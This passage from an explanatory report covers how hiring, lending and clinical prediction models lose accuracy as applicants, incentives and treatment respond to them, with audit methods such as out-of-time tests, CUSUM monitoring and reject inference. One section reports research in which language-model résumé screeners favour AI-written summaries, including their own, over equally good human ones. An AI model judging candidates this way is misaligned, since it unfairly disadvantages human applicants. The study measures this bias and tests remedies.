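| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Share of applications from workers never hired on the platform | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
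| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job per extra point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | 0.0 percentage points |

Before ChatGPT, tailoring a proposal took time, and workers who spent more time on it were also more likely to do the job well. The platform's own AI writing tool let workers produce a tailored proposal with one click. Proposals from that tool averaged 11.9 points, and the ones workers spent longer on tended to score lower.

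The last row of the table is the most important for an audit. It covers only 1,659 hired workers in the later period, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 1.7. The estimate leaves out workers nobody hired, because they have no ratings.

Galdin and Silbert also used an economic model fitted to the earlier data to simulate a market in which proposals carry no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The researchers did not observe such a change in actual hiring.

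Cui and colleagues looked more closely at the launch of the platform's AI writing tool on 19 April 2023. They analysed 5.8 million applications for 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing over eight months. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare changes in their letters with changes in other workers' letters. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and actual use raised it by 1.31. Workers who had previously written less tailored letters gained the most.

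After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted by an employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, probably because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. The correlation between a worker's reputation score, based on past work, and being contacted rose by 22%. The researchers found no change in the overall amount of hiring.

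The fall appeared within the first month, so human employers adjusted quickly. An unchanged screening model would keep rewarding tailoring. A bias audit might not reveal the problem, because women and men could pass at equal rates while the tool became worse at identifying good workers.

Reweighting would not correct an old estimate of the tool's accuracy either. It can give more weight to last year's highly tailored letters, but most of the people who wrote those letters had spent time on them, whereas this year's equally tailored letters may come from people who spent almost none. Applicants' adaptation has therefore caused an outcome shift as well as an input shift.

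### Screening models that prefer AI-written text

When the screening tool is a language model, it may respond to the style of an AI-written application. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before AI tools became common. For each résumé, a language model wrote a new summary based on the other sections. The same model then chose the stronger of the old and new summaries, shown in random order.

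After the researchers controlled for features of the writing such as length, tone and complexity, the five larger models chose their own summaries 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the human ones. A difference of 82 points means that the model chose its own summary 91% of the time. In a smaller comparison with human judges, the models favoured their own summaries even where people had preferred the human version.

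The evidence that models prefer their own writing to another model's is weaker. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries, but GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's more often than its own. When the researchers used human judgments to control for quality, none of these differences was statistically significant. Much of the effect may therefore be a preference for AI-written text in general.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five human-written summaries and AI-written versions of the same five, and the screening model picked four of the ten for interview. On average across three screening models, the AI-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so an employer's own tool may favor AI-written summaries by a different amount.

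A tool's preference for AI-written applications can change its impact ratio if groups differ in how much they use AI. Suppose a tool passes 40% of human-written applications and 52% of AI-written ones, regardless of sex. If women and men use AI equally, the ratio is 1.00. If 70% of men and 40% of women use it, 48.4% of men and 44.8% of women pass, and the ratio is 0.93. Reweighting could correct for this in principle, but employers rarely know who used AI, and Cui and colleagues note that detection tools are unreliable.

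An employer can instead measure the preference by rewriting the summaries of a few hundred saved CVs with popular AI tools and scoring both versions. The candidates are the same, so any consistent difference must come from the writing.

If the tool shows a preference, changing its instructions may help. When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, the difference fell from 79 to 30 points for LLaMA-3.3-70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. Letting two small models vote alongside GPT-4o reduced the difference to 30. Either remedy changes the system, so the employer would need to audit it again.

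### How long a validation study stays current

Employment psychologists were asking how long a validation study could be relied on well before AI. Such a study checks whether a selection test measures something that matters for the job, for example by comparing test scores with later performance. Psychologists generally call for a new study when the job, the applicants or the test has changed, rather than after a fixed period.

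The US federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule, take this approach. Under Section 5K (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000), "there are no absolutes" in deciding when a study is out of date, and employers must consider all the circumstances, including the validation method and any changes in the job or the relevant labour market. Section 3B (eCFR) lets an employer keep using a valid test until it "should reasonably be reviewed for currency", provided the employer has made a reasonable effort to find alternatives with less adverse impact.

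The guidelines' approach is harder to enforce than New York City's one-year limit, because employers and regulators can disagree about whether a change matters. But it can require a review sooner. On Freelancer.com, a study from early 2022 would have found that tailored proposals predicted good work. By spring 2024, employers were still hiring for short coding jobs, but tailoring no longer predicted good work. An employer applying section 5K would have had reason to review the study as soon as applicants began to use AI widely.

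Applicants can rewrite a cover letter in seconds but need much longer to build up a record of completed work or do better on a supervised test, so work records and test scores are likely to stay informative for longer. If a tool uses mainly these, an employer can reasonably rely on an older study of it, provided the job and the applicants are otherwise similar. For a tool that scores free text, the employer needs evidence from people who applied using current writing tools.

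## Checking whether the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes in lending

Even if a lender keeps the same model and receives the same kinds of applications, borrowers with identical records may default more often this year than last. The population stability index doesn't use repayment data, so a lender can measure this change only once it knows who has repaid.

### How a bank tests a default model

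A default model estimates the probability that a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments within a fixed period, often 12 months. Developers usually hold back some loans from the training years and test the model on them. But the held-back loans were subject to the same economic conditions as the training loans, so a good result is weak evidence of how the model will perform in the next period. An out-of-time test uses later loans instead. For example, a bank might train a model on loans from 2021 and 2022 and test it on loans from 2024.

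The bank then checks ranking and calibration separately. For ranking, it calculates the ranking accuracy (AUROC) or the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUROC minus one. For calibration, it adds up the predicted probabilities to get an expected number of defaults and compares this with the actual number. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, express the gap as

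100 × (predicted defaults − actual defaults) / actual defaults.

If a model predicts 150 defaults and 200 occur, the prediction error is −25% of actual defaults. Repeating the comparison within bands of predicted risk makes sense because errors in different bands can cancel out in the total.

A lender that approves the best-scoring half of its applicants only needs the model to rank them well. A lender that uses the probabilities to set interest rates or to decide how much money to hold against losses also needs good calibration. Lenders can check ranking and calibration only on the people they accepted, since they never learn whether the others would have repaid.

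### How old the evidence is

Suppose a bank validates a model in January 2026 and counts defaults in the first 12 months of each loan. The latest full year of loans it can use is 2024, because a loan made in December 2024 completes its 12 months in December 2025. If the bank relies on the result throughout 2026, it is using borrowers it accepted in 2024 to forecast repayments until December 2027, when the last loans approved in 2026 complete their 12 months. With a 24-month measure, which mortgage researchers often use, the latest full year would be 2023.

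A bank can get an earlier warning by counting borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months. It then needs data from older loans to measure how well early missed payments predict later defaults.

Retraining a model doesn't remove the delay in learning loan outcomes. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) simulates a lender that retrains its model every year on loans from the previous three years. The simulation treats every outcome from the previous year as known. A real lender would still be waiting to see whether many of those borrowers repaid, so its newest usable data would be older.

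### Back-testing when defaults are correlated

A back-test compares past predictions with what happened. Suppose a model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% risk of default, and 31 defaulted. The bank should expect 20 defaults, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 4.4, if defaults are independent. 31 is about 2.5 standard deviations too high, and the chance of 31 or more is about 1 in 80. The bank would probably conclude that the model underestimates risk.

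But a recession or the closure of a large local employer can push many borrowers into default together. Heinen, Kau and colleagues (2014), in *Contagion in Subprime Mortgage Defaults*, studied pairs of mortgages in Los Angeles and proposed that the dependence between defaults comes from geographic proximity and similarities between the loans. When defaults cluster like this, the yearly total varies much more than the calculation above implies.

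The Vasicek model, which underlies international rules on bank capital, is a standard way to allow for this. It assumes that each borrower's finances depend partly on a shared economic factor and partly on individual luck. Let p be the long-run default rate and ρ the correlation between two borrowers' finances. In a large portfolio, the default rate stays below the following level in a fraction q of years:

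Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(q)) / √(1 − ρ)].

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.02, ρ = 0.12 and q = 0.95, the expression in square brackets is (−2.054 + 0.346 × 1.645) / 0.938, or −1.58, which gives a default rate of 5.7%. One year in twenty will have more than about 57 defaults per 1,000 loans. About one year in five will have 31 or more, so 31 defaults are weak evidence against the model.

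A larger portfolio doesn't solve the problem when loans are correlated. If 100,000 loans were independent, the standard deviation of the default rate would be only 0.04 percentage points, but with a correlation of 0.12, the default rate would still exceed 5.7% in one year out of twenty.

Allowing for bad years also makes it harder to detect a bad model. Suppose the bank raises an alarm only when the default rate exceeds 5.7%, and the true long-run rate is 4%, twice what the model predicts. The alarm would go off in only about 22% of years. In about 31% of years, the default rate would be below the predicted 2% and the model would look too cautious, so a single good year is poor evidence that a default-prediction model is safe to keep using.

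The result depends on the correlation the bank assumes. The international capital rules use 0.04 for credit cards and 0.15 for home mortgages. With those values, the one-in-twenty level would be 3.9% for cards and 6.2% for mortgages. A bank can learn more by testing several years, including a downturn, and by comparing itself with other lenders in the same year. If only its own borrowers default more than expected, a shared shock is a less likely explanation.

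### How securitisation made a default model fail

A lender's own behaviour can also cause an outcome shift. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied US subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. They argue that a model for predicting defaults failed because lenders increasingly securitised loans, meaning they packaged them and sold them to investors. On average, lenders securitised about 35% of subprime loans in 1997–2000 and about 70% from 2001 onwards.

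A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to check whether the borrower's job is secure or the appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Rajan and colleagues call this soft information. It takes time to collect and can't be verified by investors. Investors price loans using hard information, such as the borrower's FICO credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the value of the house), so a lender that plans to sell a loan has little reason to collect anything else. In 1998, a borrower with a score of 600 might also have had to satisfy a careful loan officer to get a mortgage, but by 2006 the score might have been enough.

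Interest rates support this explanation. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in rates. By 2006 they explained 50%, which suggests that lenders were using much less additional information.

To test the effect on predictions, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, the traditional kind of credit model, to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000. They then used the unchanged model to predict defaults within 24 months on later loans. The predicted rates below are the actual default rates minus the reported average errors.

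| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Shortfall as a share of actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

The final row may understate the problem, because the data ended in May 2008, before some of the 2006 loans had reached 24 months.

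The model predicted fewer defaults over time partly because borrowers' average credit score rose, from 603 in 2000 to 636 in 2006. Anyone who monitored only the scores would have thought the loans were becoming safer.

The errors were largest among borrowers with low scores, high loan-to-value ratios or little documentation of their income and assets, for whom soft information should have mattered most. The researchers also refitted the model each year, separately for loans with low and full documentation. For 2006 loans, the model underpredicted the default rate by 20.1 percentage points in the low-documentation group and 9.8 points in the full-documentation group. For 2001 and 2002 loans, the two groups' errors did not differ significantly.

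As a control, Rajan and colleagues predicted defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was less common. The predictions were too low by only 0.9 and 1.0 points, and neither error was statistically significant.

Falling house prices are an alternative explanation mainly for loans made after 2004. The national house price index first fell below its level of two years earlier in August 2007, so loans from 2001 to 2004 had largely escaped the fall during their first 24 months. For later loans, the researchers gave the refitted model the actual change in state house prices over the following two years, which no lender could have known in advance. This reduced the shortfall from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans. House prices therefore account for roughly half of the remaining error in those years.

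Refitting the model each year reduced the shortfall for 2006 loans from 25.5 to 15.1 points. Even this reduction overstates what retraining could have achieved, because the refitted model used 24-month outcomes for loans made in 2005, which a lender in 2006 would not have had.

Recalibration alone would not have fixed the model either, because it had also become much worse at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. Its pseudo-R², a measure of how well its predictions explained individual defaults, fell from 7% on the original loans to about 1% on loans from 2006.

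### The general lesson and its limits

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past behaviour can break down when people's incentives change. Rajan and colleagues apply this "Lucas critique" to default models and argue that a longer history can make the problem worse by mixing loans made under different incentives. According to the version published in the Journal of Financial Economics, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), lenders have an incentive to make loans that look good on the characteristics investors see, even when other characteristics suggest a weaker borrower.

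A change in who bears the losses is therefore a reason for an auditor to retest a model, even if the applicants look the same on paper. The same applies if a lender starts paying staff by the number of loans they approve or stops interviewing applicants.

Kiefer and Mayock doubt that securitisation is the main explanation, because they found similar failures after investors had largely stopped buying the kind of securities that Rajan and colleagues studied. Using mortgages of all risk levels made between 2004 and 2016, they trained a model on each year's loans and tested it on the loans from every year, for 169 combinations. The table shows some of their logistic regression results. In the rows marked "Yes", the models also used the actual later changes in house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment.

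| Training year | Test year | Later economy known | Error for purchase loans | Error for refinance loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | No | −37% | −52% |
| 2007 | 2006 | No | +47% | +113% |
| 2006 | 2007 | Yes | −12% | −32% |
| 2009 | 2015 | Yes | +42% | +52% |

A model one year old could miss half of all defaults or predict more than twice as many as occurred. Perfect knowledge of the economy reduced the errors but did not remove them. Old models did much better when conditions were stable. A model trained on purchase loans from 2012 had errors between −20% and +5% on loans from 2013 to 2016.

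Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in how borrowers' characteristics relate to later events such as job loss. In 2007, a purchase loan for more than 99% of a home's value was about 18 percentage points more likely to default than one for less than 60%, other things being equal. By 2016 the difference was 0.9 points. The overall fall in defaults explains only part of this change, because the default rate fell by a factor of about seven while the difference fell by a factor of 20.

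These results show that a default model can fail without a securitisation boom. Securitisation may still have helped cause the earlier failure, because a weaker economy alone doesn't easily explain why low-documentation loans did so much worse than full-documentation loans in similar areas.

The researchers also disagree about whether training on more history helps. Kiefer and Mayock found that a mix of good and bad years generally made logistic regressions more stable but had little effect on random forests, which combine many decision trees. The random forests usually predicted the number of defaults less accurately than the logistic regressions did, so the simplicity of logistic regression was not the main problem. Training on a mix of past economic conditions can prepare a model for their return, but not for how borrowers will behave under lending practices that have not existed before.

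### Credit scores during and after the pandemic

In 2020, US lenders let many borrowers pause their payments, which is called forbearance. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) reports that about 13% of mortgage borrowers used forbearance for at least one month in the pandemic's first year. The paused payments counted as made on their credit records. Surane's *Fed: Almighty credit score isn’t as reliable POST-COVID* reports that scores rose by an average of 14 points among mortgage borrowers who used forbearance and 7 points among those who didn't.

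The federal government also paused student loan payments. Fortune's *Freezing student loan payments helped boost credit scores* (2022) compares low-income people with and without student loans. In 2016, those with student loans had an average credit score of 575, against 597 for those without. By the third quarter of 2021, the averages were 623 and 622. A lender that relied on the score would have treated the two groups as equally risky, although those with student loans had not yet had to resume payments.

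Payment relief therefore raised the scores used as inputs to default models and reduced the number of recorded defaults. An audit of loans during the relief could have suggested that a model overpredicted defaults, just before it began to underpredict them. The effect varied between markets. *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (Breeden, 2025) cites a study of online marketplace loans in which the probability of default rose from 5.6% to 7.9%.

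*The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency* (Sánchez and Mori, 2023) looked at people whose scores had risen from below 600 to above 600 over two years. It compared the share of this group at least 60 days late on a credit card with the share in the whole population. The gap grew after the pandemic and stayed wider than in the past, including the years after the 2007–09 recession. This suggests that a rise in score during the pandemic was a weaker sign of financial health than an earlier rise. But the study did not compare people with the same score before and after the pandemic, so it doesn't measure how much riskier a given score had become.

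VantageScore, which produces credit scores, argues in *The Dangerous Myth of “Credit Score Inflation”* that scores had not become inflated. It blames a weakening economy for higher default rates across score bands, though it also expected many people whose scores had benefited from forbearance to lose those gains. If defaults rise in every band, a score can still rank borrowers as accurately while a fixed cut-off of 620 lets in riskier borrowers than before.

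Some lenders left data from 2020 and 2021 out of their models, some included it unchanged and others made their own adjustments. Breeden proposes first estimating the effects of a loan's age and of each month's economic conditions, then training the model only on the remaining differences between borrowers. In tests on US mortgages, this raised the Gini coefficient by an average of 0.28 for 2020–21, equivalent to 0.14 in ranking accuracy, but made almost no difference in calmer periods.

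Breeden says the adjustment helps because it stops a model from learning patterns peculiar to the pandemic. That doesn't explain why models trained on other years also improved, as Breeden reports. The tests also used the actual economic conditions, which a lender would have to forecast. Breeden works for Deep Future Analytics, so independent replication would be especially useful.

### Machine-learning models on later borrowers

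In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model, including random forests and boosted trees, on 134,804 loans made in 2013 by the online lender LendingClub. They then tested the models on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3% between those years.

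The models' ranking accuracy met the researchers' preset criterion for stability, a fall of less than 0.02. New models trained on 2016 loans did little better on the same borrowers. The old models' probabilities no longer matched the default rate, but the researchers corrected most of the error by adding the same constant to every borrower's log-odds of default. For example, a constant that raises everyone's odds by 64% changes a 10% risk to 15% and a 30% risk to 41%, without changing the borrowers' order.

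A lender could not have made this correction in 2016, because the researchers calculated the constant from the 2016 loans' own outcomes. The tests could also have missed a smaller outcome shift. When the researchers changed some of the default labels, only the larger changes produced a clear response.

Ranking can also decline over a longer period. Rahman and Tabassum trained boosted trees on loans made before 2010 and tested them on loans from each year from 2010 to 2018. Calibration error here is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates across groups of borrowers.

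| Approach | Average ranking accuracy | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 3.5 points |
| Recalibration every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points |
| Retraining every year | 0.661 | 2.5 points |
| One retraining and two recalibrations | 0.641 | 3.2 points |

Recalibrating every year improved average calibration but made performance vary more from year to year. The researchers suggest that each adjustment may have responded partly to short-term noise. Retraining also improved ranking, but the original model was probably trained on far fewer loans than its replacements, so its age may not explain the whole difference.

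*A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) tested three models that predict loan default on later borrowers. All three became somewhat less accurate at ranking borrowers by risk, but the order of the models from best to worst stayed the same. A bank could reasonably use last year's audit to choose between models even if it no longer trusted the audit's exact accuracy figures.

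### What supervisors require

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7, its 2011 letter on model risk, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2. Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued the same guidance. The change also ended the OCC's separate 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

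SR 26-2 recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes during validation and continuing monitoring. If errors stay above the bank's own thresholds, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. The guidance also covers models from outside vendors. It sets no fixed interval between tests and no maximum error.

The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers ordinary machine-learning models but not generative AI or AI agents. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for public comments on AI models, including those two kinds.

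European rules are stricter for banks that use their own default estimates to calculate how much capital they must hold. Article 185 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to compare actual default rates regularly with the predicted rate for each risk grade. They must analyse why a rate falls outside the expected range, and raise their estimates if actual rates remain higher than expected. Their standards must also allow for business cycles. The expected range depends on how correlated a bank assumes defaults to be. A bank that treated defaults as independent would have to investigate the 31 defaults in the earlier example, while one that assumed a correlation of 0.12 could find them within its expected range.

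## Allowing for the model's own effect on its record

A model's predictions can change the records that an auditor later uses to judge it. Staff may act on a prediction and so change the outcome. An organisation may also never learn what would have happened to the people its model rejected.

### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Suppose a hospital's sepsis model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients in a year, and 300 of those 1,000 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Staff treat all 1,000 early, which prevents half of the 300 cases.

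| Measure | If nobody acted on the warnings | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases among 1,000 flagged patients | 300 | 150 |
| Sepsis cases among 9,000 other patients | 100 | 100 |
| Precision (share of flagged patients with sepsis) | 30% | 15% |
| Sensitivity (share of sepsis cases flagged) | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value (share of unflagged patients without sepsis) | 98.9% | 98.9% |

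Precision seems to have halved, although the model is as good as before. The negative predictive value is unchanged because staff treated only flagged patients. If staff also saw the risk scores and treated some patients just below the alert threshold, the negative predictive value would look higher than it really is.

The size of the distortion depends on how much staff trust the model. If they treat half of the flagged patients in the first year and all of them in the second, recorded precision falls from 22.5% to 15%. A forecast of no change would miss this drop, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model had deteriorated.

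In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect with a published hospital model. They altered the records as if staff had treated more of the flagged patients and prevented some of the bad outcomes. Ranking accuracy fell as treatment became more common and more effective, even though the predictions stayed the same. Ansari and colleagues warn that a hospital could respond by abandoning a model that was helping its patients.

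### When acting on a prediction makes it come true

Acting on a prediction can also make the predicted outcome more likely. A bank may charge a risky borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In a medical example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts death.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients while its ranking accuracy improves. In the paper's example, a hospital stops giving palliative radiotherapy to cancer patients with a poor predicted chance of surviving six months. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

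Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing tumours survived six months. Under the new policy, only 20 of those with fast-growing tumours survive, so 20 more patients die. The model's ranking accuracy still rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' outcomes are further apart.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple case in which doctors treated two groups of patients alike before the model was introduced. In this case, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nobody's outcome. Steady calibration is therefore poor evidence that a model helps patients. To find out whether it does, a hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without the model, ideally in a randomised trial.

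### Performative prediction and retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their framework also covers applicants who adapt to a screening tool. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses the narrower term "outcome performativity" for cases where the outcome depends on both a person's characteristics and the prediction about that person.

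Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using it. If ℓ measures the prediction error on one case, retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ on cases from D(θₜ).

The new model then changes the outcomes again. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles at a single stable model if

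ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data move when the model's settings change, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β limits how quickly the function's slope changes. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. The proof assumes unlimited data and a fixed relationship between the model and the outcomes it produces.

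*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which patients have a 50% risk of an illness without treatment and a 10% risk with it. Suppose the share of patients that doctors treat is proportional to the predicted risk, and reaches 100% when the prediction is 50%. The first model correctly predicts 50%, so doctors treat everyone and only 10% fall ill. A retrained model predicts 10%, so doctors treat a fifth of the patients and 42% fall ill. The next predictions are 42%, 16% and 37%, and they eventually settle at about 28%. With squared error, γ equals β, so the convergence condition is ε < 1, and in this example ε is 0.8.

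If doctors instead treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 30% and nobody else, the predictions alternate between 50% and 10% forever. A small change in the prediction can now change everyone's treatment, so the condition fails.

A stable prediction can still be a poor guide to treatment. When the model predicts a 28% risk, doctors treat only 56% of these patients, although all of them have a 50% risk without treatment. An auditor who found that 28% fell ill would call the model well calibrated.

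Scotland's SPARRA score, which predicts emergency hospital admissions, has this problem. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that when researchers developed version 4, family doctors could already see version 3 scores and might act on them. Version 4 may therefore underestimate the risk of patients whom doctors had helped because of their version 3 scores.

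### Outcomes that exist only for accepted applicants

An audit of how loans or hires turned out is direct evidence only about the people the organisation accepted, because nobody sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid or how well they would have done the job. Selection rates and impact ratios avoid this problem because they don't require outcome data.

Medicine has a similar problem, called verification bias. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that a test result can affect whether a patient gets a definitive examination, such as a biopsy. If doctors rarely examine patients with negative results, they will miss many of the test's errors.

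*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data on rejected applicants. Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including loans it would normally have refused. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of 39,579 normally accepted loans. Monedo historically accepted 20–40% of applicants, so if the two samples are otherwise comparable, about 73–84% of the people it rejected would have fallen that far behind.

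The random loans also show that an audit of accepted loans can be misleading. When the researchers tested models only on accepted applicants, their estimates of ranking accuracy were typically wrong by 0.12, which could easily change a lender's decision about whether to keep a model.

### Monitoring only untreated patients

A hospital can exclude the effect of treatment by auditing the model only on untreated patients. But if staff trust the model, most of these patients have low predicted risks, and the mix of risks changes whenever their trust does. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) address this in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* by comparing outcomes over time among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. If 20% of untreated patients with a 20% prediction used to fall ill and 30% do now, the model's calibration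 has probably changed, however many such patients staff treated.

This works under either of two assumptions:

- **Conditional exchangeability:** among patients with the same predicted risk, the choice to treat doesn't depend on what would happen without treatment. The hospital can also match patients on other recorded factors that influence the choice.
- **Time-constant selection bias:** doctors may use unrecorded information, so untreated patients may differ from others with the same prediction, but the difference in risk stays the same over time.

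The method is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The hospital first estimates the usual relationship between predictions and outcomes, using data from a period when it believes the model was stable. For each later untreated patient, it calculates how far the outcome departs from that relationship and adds up the departures. The method signals a change if the total since any earlier date exceeds a limit. The researchers set the limit by simulating many sets of outcomes in which nothing had changed.

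In their simulations, a simpler monitor that tracked the overall error rate raised many false alarms when doctors' trust changed but the model's calibration did not. Another monitor gave more weight to untreated patients who had been likely to receive treatment. When trust was high, it never detected a real decline, even when given the true probabilities of treatment, because almost no high-risk patients remained untreated.

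The new method detected more declines than the alternatives at low and medium trust, and about as many as a Bayesian method at high trust. But high trust generally delayed detection. In the sepsis example, if staff treated 95% of flagged patients, only 50 would remain untreated. If 15 of those 50 had sepsis, the 95% interval for precision would run from about 17% to 43%.

Feng and colleagues also tested what happens when the second assumption fails. In the worst case, doctors began to rely more on an unrecorded risk factor just as the model deteriorated, and the method's chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%.

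They then replayed the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco through a model that predicts nausea after an operation. Monitoring began in December 2019 and raised an alarm in late 2020. Possible causes include new practices for giving anti-nausea drugs and a different mix of patients during the pandemic. The researchers had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm. Because the simulation used past records, it didn't test how well the method works when doctors respond to the model.

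### Withholding or ignoring the score at random

The most direct remedy is to choose some people at random and make decisions about them without the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call this group a holdout set. Its members receive the usual care, so their outcomes show what happens without the model. The choice has to be random because patients whose doctors saw a score and decided not to treat them may differ from the rest.

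Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout set would go without the score, and some might not get aspirin they needed. The researchers argue that refusing to use a holdout set can be less ethical than using one, because an inaccurate update would then affect everyone. Under their assumptions, the total harm grows at most in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N. A population eight times as large would have at most about four times the harm, or half as much per person.

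The harm to the holdout group can still be serious. To estimate a precision of 30% to within 5 percentage points, the sepsis hospital would need to withhold about 323 alerts. Since early treatment prevents 15 cases per 100 flagged patients, about 48 more patients would develop sepsis.

Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding a score becomes harder to justify once the tool is part of standard care. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that TREWS, a sepsis warning system, reduced deaths in hospital. A hospital that accepted this evidence could hardly justify hiding TREWS alerts from doctors. A holdout group makes more sense when a tool is new and nobody knows whether it helps.

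In lending, the equivalent is to approve some applicants whatever their score. Monedo's 1,967 random loans included about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normally accepted ones would have. Bad loans lose the lender money and may leave borrowers with debts they can't repay. The law can also prevent lenders from approving applicants this way. US mortgage lenders, for example, must make a reasonable, good-faith determination that a borrower can repay, so they can't ignore evidence that an applicant cannot.

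An employer could interview a random sample of the applicants its tool rejected. This costs less than hiring them, but it doesn't show how well they would work. For jobs that require a licence, the employer would have to limit the sample to licensed applicants.

### Inferring what rejected applicants would have done

A lender that can't approve loans at random can estimate the missing outcomes for rejected applicants, a method called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues tested it separately for training models and for evaluating them.

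The gains for training were small. A model trained only on accepted applicants had a ranking accuracy of 0.798 on the random loans. The researchers' method raised this to 0.817 by adding selected rejected applicants with inferred outcomes. None of the established methods exceeded 0.804, and treating every rejected applicant as a bad risk lowered accuracy to 0.668.

Evaluation improved much more, with the typical error in estimated ranking accuracy falling from 0.12 to 0.01. The researchers used an existing credit model to estimate each rejected applicant's probability of default, then drew an outcome at random with that probability. They calculated the new model's accuracy on accepted and rejected applicants together and averaged it over many draws.

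This is strong evidence for one lender, but the method depends on the existing model's estimates for people whose repayment the lender never saw. It also becomes less accurate if staff overrule the score for reasons they don't record, though in the researchers' simulations it still did better than ignoring rejected applicants. A lender can't use reject inference if it has deleted rejected applicants' data or isn't legally allowed to keep it. Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that storing this data raises difficult questions about privacy and consumer protection.

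### Estimating performance without the model's influence

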